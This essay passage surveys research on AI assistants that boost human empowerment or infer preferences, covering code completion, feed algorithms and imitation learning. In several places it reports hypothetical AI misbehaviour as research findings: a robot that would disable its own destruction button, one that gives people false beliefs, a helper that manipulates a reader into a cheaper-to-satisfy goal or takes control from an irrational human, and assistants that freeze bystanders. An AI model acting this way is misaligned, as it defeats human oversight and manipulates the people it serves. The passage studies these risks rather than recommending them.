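| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistant that inferred the person's goal failed when it moved a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so it left the block there. An assistant that increases the person's empowerment would move the block, because the person could then reach one more space.

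Du and colleagues also tested the idea with real people steering a simulated lunar lander. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so they instead measured how widely the craft's final states varied after random actions. The assistant learned to stabilise the craft, and people succeeded more often. But this shortcut counts variety even when the person's actions don't cause it, so the faulty lift would score highly.

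Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the simulated random actions with a learned estimate of effective empowerment. They used contrastive learning, in which a model learns to pick out the true match from a set of false ones. Given a situation and both players' actions, their model learns to recognise the future that really followed among futures taken from other moments. It also learns to do this without seeing the person's action. If seeing the action helps a lot, the action mattered. The difference between the two scores estimates

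log( P(future | situation, person's action) / P(future | situation) )

In the house with eight open rooms, each room has a probability of 1/8 until the person chooses one, and the chosen room's probability then becomes 1. The ratio of these two probabilities is 8, and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits. The assistant receives this quantity as its reward, so it learns to bring about situations in which the person's actions make a large difference later.

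Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where β describes how rationally the person acts. An assistant that increases effective empowerment therefore also raises the minimum that the person's average reward could be. The proof assumes a long time horizon and a world in which the person can eventually reach any state. It also averages over goals spread evenly across all states, so someone who wants the table upside down in the bath counts as much as someone who wants it in the dining room. Real goals are not spread like this, and the result doesn't guarantee anything to a particular person.

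In puzzles with more blocks than Du and colleagues had used, an assistant using their older estimate did worse than one that moved at random, while an assistant using the learned estimate still helped. The new assistant also did best in Overcooked, a cooking game for two. In a cramped kitchen it scored 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 39 for one that inferred the reward. In another kitchen it waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that it was following its partner's lead so that the partner's action would have more effect.

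No real people took part in these experiments, and the partner in Overcooked was a behavioural clone. The comparison with reward inference is also weak evidence, because in two of the three kitchens the reward-inference assistant did no better than a random one.

### Copying up to the next decision

Ellis and colleagues applied this idea to language models in a method called Empower. They observed that a programmer typing boilerplate, the standard code that nearly every program needs, has little influence over what comes next because that code is predictable. If an assistant writes the boilerplate, the programmer's next keystroke has more influence over what follows.

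The training data need only contain finished text. Ellis and colleagues take a program and cut it at a random point. A language model that sees only the part before the cut then gives a probability to each token its writer produced next. The method keeps the longest continuation of i tokens that satisfies

−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η

and fine-tunes the assistant to produce that continuation. The threshold η sets how much doubt to allow. At η = 0.32, the joint probability must stay above 2^(−0.32), or about 0.80.

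Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60. The joint probability is 0.99 after one token, 0.96 after two, 0.91 after three and 0.55 after four. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The rule adds up doubt from every token, so a continuation can also end where there is no decision to make. If every token has a probability of 0.99, it stops after 22 tokens. With a higher threshold, a continuation can run past real decisions. At η = 4, which Ellis and colleagues used in their study with real people, the joint probability only has to stay above 0.0625, so a continuation could run through three even two-way choices in a row, which have a joint probability of 0.125.

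The assistant is trained by behavioural cloning, and the stopping rule only sets how much of each example it copies. It imitates the routine parts and stops before the person's own choice begins.

The link between this rule and empowerment is looser than it first appears. Ellis and colleagues derive it from the fact that the information an action carries about the future can't exceed the uncertainty about the action itself:

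I(next token; future text) ≤ H(next token)

The inequality therefore shows that predictable text gives the writer little control, but not that unpredictable text gives them much. For example, it is hard to predict whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "result", but the choice has little effect on what the program does.

Predictability also reflects what writers usually do, which may differ from what this writer needs. If 95 out of 100 programmers sort a list in ascending order at a given place in the code, the rule classes that line as routine, and the five who need descending order have to notice the mistake and reject it.

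A better predictor makes this harder to avoid. A model that knew a programmer well could foresee many of their real decisions, and under the rule the assistant would make those as well. Ellis and colleagues did not show their predictor the programming problem, so it could predict less of the solution. An assistant that had read the problem and years of the same person's code would stop far less often.

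### Tests with simulated and real programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models on solutions to 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. They tested each assistant on 554 new problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion on each turn, then wrote up to ten tokens. Some comparison assistants learned to copy a fixed number of tokens from the same solutions.

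| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Solved with Empower | Solved with a copy of the next 20 tokens | Solved with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
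| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |

The preprint's abstract gives an average gain of 192% over a supervised baseline. The detailed results don't support that figure, because the gains over the 20-token copy range from 31% to 191%. The abstract Ellis and colleagues published at a 2026 conference omits the figure.

The comparison is still informative because Empower and the copies were trained on the same text with the same loss and differed only in where the examples ended. In four of the six cases, the 20-token copy did worse than a model with no extra training. That model, when limited to ten-token suggestions, solved fewer problems than Empower in every case, so short suggestions don't explain Empower's advantage either. With Llama as the programmer, the ten-token suggestions were accepted more often than Empower's but led to fewer correct programs, so acceptance is a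 poor measure of help.

In the study with real people, 18 participants each worked on one of two short Python problems. They spent 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant was a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

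| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These averages imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model, while Empower showed a third as much text. Participants may have liked Empower mainly because it interrupted them less, since they didn't find its suggestions significantly more relevant.

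The studies compared Empower with imitators only in simulation, and the study with people did not include an imitator. The method is meant to learn from a person's own text, but a language model wrote all the solutions used for training, and nobody checked that they were correct. Every task was also a self-contained programming puzzle, whereas a programmer at work may have to decide whether to build a feature at all.

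### Options a person doesn't want

Jacob Cannell's post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* quotes an early argument for the measure. More sugar gives a bacterium more places it can move to, higher status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money gives a person more opportunities. If nearly every goal is easier to reach with more options, an assistant could help with nearly all of a person's goals at once by giving them more options.

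But people often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, and that nobody wants an assistant to discourage them from having a child for that reason. In the discussion of Cannell's post, Stephen Zhao cites tourists who board a submarine and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. Other critics add that people want to have fun and avoid pain for their own sake, not as a means to further choices.

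Becoming a parent is itself an option, so an assistant that prevented it would reduce the couple's control. But their remaining options shrink when they make that choice, so an assistant that counts options at every moment would prefer them to keep putting it off.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, deal with this by measuring power over goals. For every goal a person might have, they calculate C, the probability that the person would achieve it, reduced for any delay. The person's power in bits is

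power = log₂ Σ C^ζ

with the sum taken over all possible goals. Someone who can choose among k goals and be certain of achieving any of them has log₂ k bits, just as in the example of the rooms. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. At ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham prefer, two certain goals are worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth nothing.

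This measure also allows for mistakes. Channel capacity rises with every extra option, even if the person can't find the right one among them. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who sometimes picks the wrong item from a menu, and does so more often as the menu grows. If the person is about seven times as likely to pick the item they want as any other given item, the best menu has six items and gives them 1.09 bits. A menu of twenty items gives them only 0.65 bits, although its channel capacity is 4.3 bits.

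A robot that increases this kind of power has a reason to hesitate before an irreversible step, because the order may be a mistake and carrying it out ends the person's chance to change their mind. It also has a reason to obey eventually, since a goal the robot never lets them reach adds nothing to their power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, where the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, the robot asks for one confirmation and then acts. The couple in the earlier example would have to answer an unnecessary question, but they could have their child.

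Heitzig and Potham find that, by the same reasoning, their robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help with all their other goals. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that made them cooperate better. They therefore suggest that the robot should favour actions that increase people's power without always taking the highest-scoring one, since the formula probably misses something important. Their paper is theoretical, and they have not yet tested the robot with people.

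Training an assistant on what people say they like has the opposite weakness, because a person may like an answer that leaves them with less control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines the preference models that developers use to score a chatbot's answers. It argues that if these models mostly capture a user's satisfaction at the time, they may not reliably reduce the risk of disempowering people, and that developers should make empowerment an explicit part of the score. Empower's stopping rule wouldn't be enough for this, because a user who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job wants it to go past the decision point, and the rule includes no test for when that is good for them.

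### What the assistant loses by ignoring the goal

Du and colleagues found that when an assistant guessed the goal from a short list that included the right one, the person reached it in about half as many steps as with the assistant that increased empowerment. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) say in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* that the empowerment method typically performs worse than methods that infer the goal, because it doesn't help the person towards any particular goal.

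McMahan and colleagues' alternative lets the person steer and overrides an action only if the machine's action would be better for every possible goal. A pilot landing a spacecraft might be aiming for any spot on the ground, but flipping the craft over would not help reach any of them. The machine compares the two actions by using a trained expert to score both under each goal. They prove that this method does not make a near-perfect pilot worse. Eight people who tested it on a lunar lander landed better with it and preferred it both to flying alone and to a system that adjusted every action.

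This rule is more cautious than empowerment and helps in fewer situations. A robot that follows it would catch a falling table but would never fetch the chairs for a user who might want the toolbox instead.

The assistance games of the previous section are less cautious but provide help faster, and the two approaches can be combined. Du and colleagues suggest an assistant that infers goals but switches to increasing empowerment when it can't identify the goal or a wrong guess would be too risky. Heitzig and Potham would let the robot start with no view about the person's goals and add beliefs about them as it learns. Either combination would bring back some of the risk that the assistant confidently helps towards the wrong goal, though the person would keep more ways to recover.

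### People the assistant isn't helping

In most of these experiments, the user and the assistant are alone. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander with their own goals whom the assistant isn't trying to help. They generated 400 small grids with walls and movable boxes. In each, they measured whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of grids in which this happened.

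| What the assistant can do | When it increases the user's empowerment | When it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

One assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Yang and colleagues titled an earlier version of the paper *When Empowerment Disempowers*, but in these results goal inference does worse than empowerment, especially when the assistant is more capable. They suspect that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and learns to stop them. The assistant that increased empowerment already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so it gained less by freezing them.

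The grids are tiny, and the simulated bystanders never change their behaviour in response to the assistant. But the problem can arise even when the assistant's goal is well designed. For example, a scheduling assistant that books all the best meeting rooms for a manager is doing its job, but it leaves everyone else with fewer rooms.

The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's control as well. When Yang and colleagues trained assistants to increase the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained control in 52% of the grids where they had previously lost it, with no significant effect in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less. The mathematics doesn't determine how much weight each person should have, and Myers and colleagues note that someone could reverse the sign of the measure and use it to hold back political opponents. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language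 Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the same quantity to evaluate AI agents, and Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to increase its own empowerment would produce a general power-seeker.

Heitzig and Potham propose a formula that protects whoever has the least control:

total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

Here the sum is over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection. If ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1 and the total is 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, and the total falls below 0 however much the other gains. An assistant that followed this formula wouldn't take away a bystander's last choice to give its user a thousand more, so it would sometimes do less for the person who bought it than a rival product would.

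## Whether behaviour shows what a person wants

Machines that copy people, predict them or infer their goals all learn from what people do. But someone who finishes a bag of crisps every evening may say they want to eat better. After thinking it over, they may decide the crisps are fine and that they would rather give up the television they watch while eating them. A machine could go by what this person does, what they say they want, or what they would endorse on reflection, and it would act differently in each case.

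Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) use "normative preferences" for what people would rationally prefer, and argue that designers often assume behaviour reveals these preferences.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that observes what its owner eats, learns their preferences and keeps the kitchen stocked. Suppose the owner eats crisps whenever there are any in the house, and so seldom buys them. The pantry will correctly predict that the owner would eat more crisps, and will fill a shelf with them.

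Morewedge and colleagues give several real examples. Most smokers want to quit, so an algorithm trained on their habits learns a preference they don't endorse. People may save more for retirement when the deductions come out of future raises than when they come out of present income, so whether an algorithm infers that people like to save would depend on which setting it was trained in. Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones.

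The smoker has a settled wish but acts against it out of habit. The saver may have no settled wish, since the amount saved depends on how the employer sets up the deductions. The watch list may not be the better guide to which films people want, because they enjoy many of the lowbrow ones.

An experiment can sometimes show how much of a behaviour is habit. Morewedge and colleagues cite a study that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards they used Facebook 22% less than before and reported greater wellbeing.

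### One cigarette, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty goes deeper than a few known biases. They split a person into a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns that goal into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and irrationality. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

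p(R) = π

Suppose someone at a bus stop lights a cigarette. At least four pairs of planner and reward predict this.

| How the person chooses | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest value | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest value | −1 | 0 |
| Smokes whatever the values are | 0 | 0 |
| Usually takes the best action, but gives in to cravings | −1 | 0 |

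If a helper believes the person wants to smoke, it offers a light. If it believes the person wants to quit, it offers nicotine gum. If it believes the person has no goal, it has no reason to do anything.

More observation doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The person is perfectly rational under a reward function that gives 1 to whatever they do in each situation and 0 to everything else. If the sign of every reward is reversed, the same behaviour means that the person always chooses the worst action. A planner that ignores rewards and outputs the person's behaviour fits any goal, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

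This can lead to large losses for the person being helped. Suppose a helper must choose between two actions, one worth 1 to the person and the other −1, but can't tell which is which. Picking either one risks a loss of 2 compared with the right choice. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest possible one.

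There is a milder ambiguity even when the observer knows that the person acts well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour fixes a reward only up to a change that depends on the situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the alternatives as

new reward = old reward + β × (average h of the next situation) − h of the current situation

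where β is the discount and h can be any function. For example, a person walking to a station might value only arriving, or might also gain a little with each street nearer and lose it again with each street further away. They would take the same route. The choice among these rewards can matter if the world changes, but some predictions about changed circumstances hold whichever reward is correct. A helper that confuses R with −R has no such comfort, because it works against the person from the start.

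### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists normally reject absurd theories by preferring simple ones, but this does not rule out the perverse smoker. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward. Any such program can produce the person's behaviour by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines of code can then build the perfectly rational, perfectly perverse or indifferent account from that behaviour, so these accounts are always close to the shortest possible.

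A sensible account probably has to be longer than the perverse one. In one cited experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible account has to state how large each such bias is and what the person would have paid without it. If, to use invented numbers, the perverse account takes 50 bits more to describe than the behaviour itself and the sensible one takes 1,000 bits more, a Bayesian learner that favours short explanations will practically ignore the sensible one.

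The proof covers only part of this argument. It assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible accounts are longer. Their evidence is that people disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them, so a sensible account must include choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. But even if this conjecture is false, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in a sensible account produces another account of almost the same length with the opposite goal.

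Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares goals with physical theories. If two theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one an engineer uses. But the choice between two goals that predict the same behaviour can matter a great deal, because a helper also acts on the goal it infers.

### Assumptions, mechanisms and answers

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine would need some of these "normative assumptions" too. The assistance games described earlier already include one, a model of how people act on a goal.

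Developers can learn something about how people err from tasks whose goal they already know. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes how researchers estimated people's driving skill by assuming that the drivers didn't want to hit obstacles. This works as long as people make similar errors elsewhere, but developers can't infer much from someone's driving errors about how that person handles a nicotine craving.

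Another possibility is to examine how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which Bob could beat only if he held two particular cards. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that he has the cards. Her goals in the two cases are opposite, but the call is rational in both.

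If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would still have to know what each quantity in the program stood for, and finding the equivalent in a brain is much harder. A friend could watch Alice play other hands, including some where she knew what Bob held, but would already be assuming a lot about what people like Alice want.

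The friend could also ask her what she wants. Her answer is more behaviour, and a perverse planner could make her say the opposite of what she wants, so the friend would have to assume that her answer reflects what she wants. That assumption is usually a good one, though people can be wrong about themselves. Morewedge and colleagues note that people often know they prefer one dish to another without knowing how they came to prefer it, and conclude that stated preferences can't fully replace behaviour.

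Interpreting an honest answer can also be difficult. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), interviews helped people express preferences they had left out when writing their own specification for a feed. They approved the additions but didn't prefer the resulting feeds. The interviews had identified what people cared about but not which preferences mattered most, and the researchers have since added a step in which people rank them.

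### The gap in a social media feed

Most social media companies rank posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or linger, which amounts to a large-scale test of revealed preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, examined the results on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like these.

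| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| User wants tweets like these | +0.06 |
| User wants tweets like these (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

Engagement was therefore a slightly useful guide to what people said they wanted overall, but a misleading one for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent is a poor sign that someone wants the political tweets they see. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats, and the study compared the two feeds at only one point in time.

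Milli and colleagues then chose, from each person's 20 or so tweets, the ten that the person most wanted. This feed contained less anger and fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, but hostility towards those opponents stayed about as common. A reader might want each of those ten tweets and still, on reflection, object to such a one-sided feed.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a 2026 study of young adults, supports this distinction. Feeds based on stated preferences resembled the engagement-ranked feed even less than a randomly ordered feed did. Yet they included about as many opposing political views as the engagement-ranked feed, and participants said they wanted to see diverse views. People may express different preferences when asked about a whole feed than when asked about one tweet at a time.

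A newer study suggests why engagement misleads. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 US users of X about their personal values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. On average, users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted.

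Likes and reposts mostly matched people's values, but replies matched them much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but X was known to give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The algorithm may therefore have learned from people arguing with posts they disliked. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their record of individual engagement covers only 961 actions by 149 people. In a replication, the correlation with promoted values was still negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

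A reply, like the cigarette, is ambiguous evidence of what a person wants. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said after the study came out that X now gives predicted replies a 15-fold boost if the post is from a friend. He said this change greatly reduced the number of posts designed to make people angry. In effect, X added the normative assumption that a reply to a friend is better evidence of interest than a reply to a stranger, which it could not have learned from the number of replies alone.

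Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, came closer to measuring what people endorse. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one set of models to predict the first answer and another to predict the second. In the main experiment, 6,488 new people responded to 42 of the articles and received a recommendation from the remaining ten. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of model recommended different articles.

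| Outcome | Recommended by "actual" preference | Recommended by "ideal" preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the choice of target affects people. An assistant judged by clicks or enjoyment would learn to recommend the first kind of article, such as one about a celebrity paternity scandal, and people would feel worse off than if it had recommended personal finance tips. But people rated a single article, right after reading it. Some may also have felt they ought to benefit from the finance tips.

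### What the machine does with a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't affect a machine that only copies. All four explanations of the cigarette predict the same action, so the machine can copy it without choosing between them. But it reproduces the person's errors along with their goals. *The Inversion Problem* gives the example of an algorithm that automates a radiologist's work. Its designers want the radiologist's considered judgement, but they train it on diagnoses made in the moment, and tired experts make systematic errors. Copying can make such errors easier to see. When Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on its past decisions, the algorithm revealed a gender bias that nobody had noticed in the individual decisions.

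Predicting what a person would do with more resources still raises the question of whether behaviour shows what they want. A developer who asks what the radiologist would say after a good night's sleep has assumed that tiredness is a source of error and not part of the radiologist's judgement, and few people would object to that. More time wouldn't necessarily help with the smoker, though. Many smokers who want to quit have wanted to for years, so an accurate model may predict that they would keep smoking if given another year.

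A machine that infers goals has to separate the goal from the error, and a mistake can lead it to override the person. Suppose a news app can leave a reader alone, which is worth 10 to them, or get them hooked on puzzles. It is 99% sure that the reader's original goal is still the right one, and by that goal a life with the puzzles is worth 9.5. There is a 1% chance that the hooked reader's enthusiasm shows what they really want, in which case the puzzles are worth 100 because they are so easy to supply. The app expects

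0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.4

from hooking the reader, so it does. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same reasoning to show that an uncertain helper may gain by changing people's behaviour to suit a goal that is easier to satisfy.

In this example, the reader was already choosing well. If the reader makes mistakes, the helper also gains by correcting them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot serving people's preferences as well as possible "would take control away from an irrational human". They note that their model leaves out self-determination, which most people would want. A person can also object, but a helper convinced that its user is acting on a craving may treat the objection as part of the craving.

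An assistant that increases a person's control can offer a smoker both cigarettes and nicotine gum without working out which they want. This may be very unhelpful to someone trying to quit. The assistant may also have to make choices that can't be settled by measuring control, such as whether to enrol an employee in a pension by default. The employee can join or stay out under either default, so they have 1 bit of control in both cases, but the default may well determine whether they end up with a pension.

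Measuring control by the person's actual behaviour doesn't solve this. Suppose the employee has a 90% chance of ending up in the pension if the assistant enrols them and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Their effective empowerment is 0.47 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. The assistant would leave them out because their choice is then harder to predict, whether or not they want the pension. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for human error, but it needs an estimate of how well the person would pursue every possible goal. Behaviour shows only how they pursue the goals they have, so this estimate depends on further assumptions about the planner.

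### Models fitted to a past self

Even if a machine had learned exactly what someone wanted, the person could change. Suppose someone eats meat at dinner every day for ten years and then becomes a vegetarian. A model that counts every dinner equally still gives meat a probability of 98% after 60 meatless dinners, and 91% after a year of them. If the model orders the groceries, the person will keep finding meat in the fridge, and the model will count any they eat as new evidence that they want it.

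The model could give older dinners less weight. If a dinner's weight halves every 30 days, the probability of meat falls to 25% after 60 days without meat. But the same weighting raises the probability from almost zero to 28% when a long-standing vegetarian eats meat every day on a fortnight's holiday. No single half-life is right for both cases, because behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone has changed their mind or lapsed.

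Morewedge and colleagues say that algorithms can cope when only people's behaviour changes, but developers have to retrain or replace a model when people's underlying preferences change too. Someone has to notice the change in preferences, and the person whose preferences changed may be the only one who can.

Sometimes an algorithm has changed what a person wants. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. A model trained on these users afterwards would learn preferences that the feed algorithm had helped to form, and turning that algorithm off would not restore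 the old ones.

One response is to keep asking people what they want. Branwen's personal model would do this every day, and *Compass* (2026) tests a narrower version in which people update their preferences for a video feed while using it. In a study with 15 people, viewers spent a significantly larger share of their time on videos they had asked to see more of with this system than with a comparison system. The study is small and the case is fairly easy, since a person watching a video can readily say whether they want more like it.

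Behaviour is harder to interpret when people want a machine to hold them to an earlier decision. A smoker might tell an assistant on Monday to refuse any order for cigarettes, then try to place one on Friday. A model that favours recent behaviour would fill the order, although the smoker gave the instruction because they expected the craving. But if the model always followed the instruction, the smoker would have no way to change their mind. The smoker could settle this in advance by requiring a day's delay before the assistant lifts the ban, which is long enough for most cravings to pass.

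## What happens when the copy is imperfect

Even when someone's behaviour shows exactly what they want, a machine may be unable to reproduce it, perhaps because it lacks the person's speed or has seen too few examples. Every trained copy falls short of the original in some way, and a copy trained only to resemble the person can fall short in ways that are very unhelpful to them.

### The closest copy can be useless

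In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a robot that is too slow to copy a person stacking blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

Anyone who wanted a stack of blocks would choose slow stacking over failure. But the person fails one time in twenty and never stacks slowly, so failing makes the robot more like the person than stacking slowly does. The table compares three robots. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the robot's and the person's probabilities for any single event.

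| Robot | Trials in which it does what the person does | Total variation distance | KL divergence, robot first | Piles completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0% |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.25% | 0.95 | infinite | 95% |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | 1 | infinite | 100% |

The divergence is 3.0 (ln 20) because this robot always does something the person does one time in twenty. Any chance of slow stacking makes the divergence infinite. Total variation distance is slightly less severe because it doesn't distinguish between always failing and failing 5% of the time, but it doesn't favor the useful option.

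Behavioural cloning uses the divergence with the person's distribution as the first argument. This is infinite for all three robots because none of them ever stacks quickly, as the person does. Suppose instead that the robot manages a fast stack once in a thousand trials. The divergence is 6.36 if it fails in all the others and 6.51 if it fails in 5% of trials and stacks slowly in the rest, so by this measure the robot that nearly always fails is still the better copy.

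This result depends on what the developers record. If they record only whether the pile stood, a robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time counts as an exact copy of the person. For toy blocks, that is clearly the better thing to record, but nothing in the demonstrations shows that speed doesn't matter. The developers have to decide whether it does based on what the person wants the blocks for.

Cohen, answering Christiano in 2019, didn't see why a good enough predictor would fail in this way. He accepted that an imitator might if it had too few examples or reasoned too crudely, but otherwise he expected it to learn every human ability it could.

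For a learner that can't represent fast stacking, more examples make things worse. Suppose a Bayesian learner compares two hypotheses about the person, both of which give fast stacking a probability of one in a thousand. Under the first, the person fails whenever they don't stack fast. Under the second, they fail in 5% of trials and otherwise stack slowly. Each observed failure is about twenty times as likely under the first hypothesis, while fast stacks are equally likely under both. After 100 demonstrations, consisting of 95 fast stacks and five failures, the learner favours the hypothesis of near-constant failure by about 3.2 million to one.

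Cohen's reply is stronger for a learner without this limit, because such a learner would correctly predict that the person usually stacks quickly. But a robot with a slow arm can't do what it predicts, and the prediction doesn't determine what the robot does instead. This problem mostly disappears if the person demonstrates by steering the robot's own arm, because the recordings then show successful slow stacking.

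### Meeting halfway

Christiano's own fix also changes the demonstrations. He proposed a game with a person, a machine and an evaluator that tries to tell their work apart. The machine tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to pass for the machine as far as possible while always completing the task.

In the block example, the evaluator soon learns that a stack built in three seconds is the person's, so the person slows down to ten seconds. The person no longer gives the machine failures to copy, and the machine's best way to fool the evaluator is to stack the blocks slowly, which is what the person wanted.

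For this to work, the evaluator has to recognise a failed attempt, and the person has to understand what in their behaviour identifies them. In the block example this is obvious. If the evaluator is a neural network that detects tiny movements of the gripper, the person might need an explanation from it, or many rounds of trial and error.

The machine also learns only what both players can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine learns no way of moving. Cohen thought that the scheme might get the worst of both worlds, or at least do no better than imitation. That criticism is fair for a task that the machine could do only in ways no person can, but it is too harsh for the block robot, which goes from completing no piles to completing them all.

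Christiano accepted that playing the game takes a lot of work. After training, he would have the machine act alone most of the time and check it occasionally. In a check, the machine would choose an action but not carry it out. The person would choose one without seeing the machine's, and the evaluator would guess which choice was the machine's.

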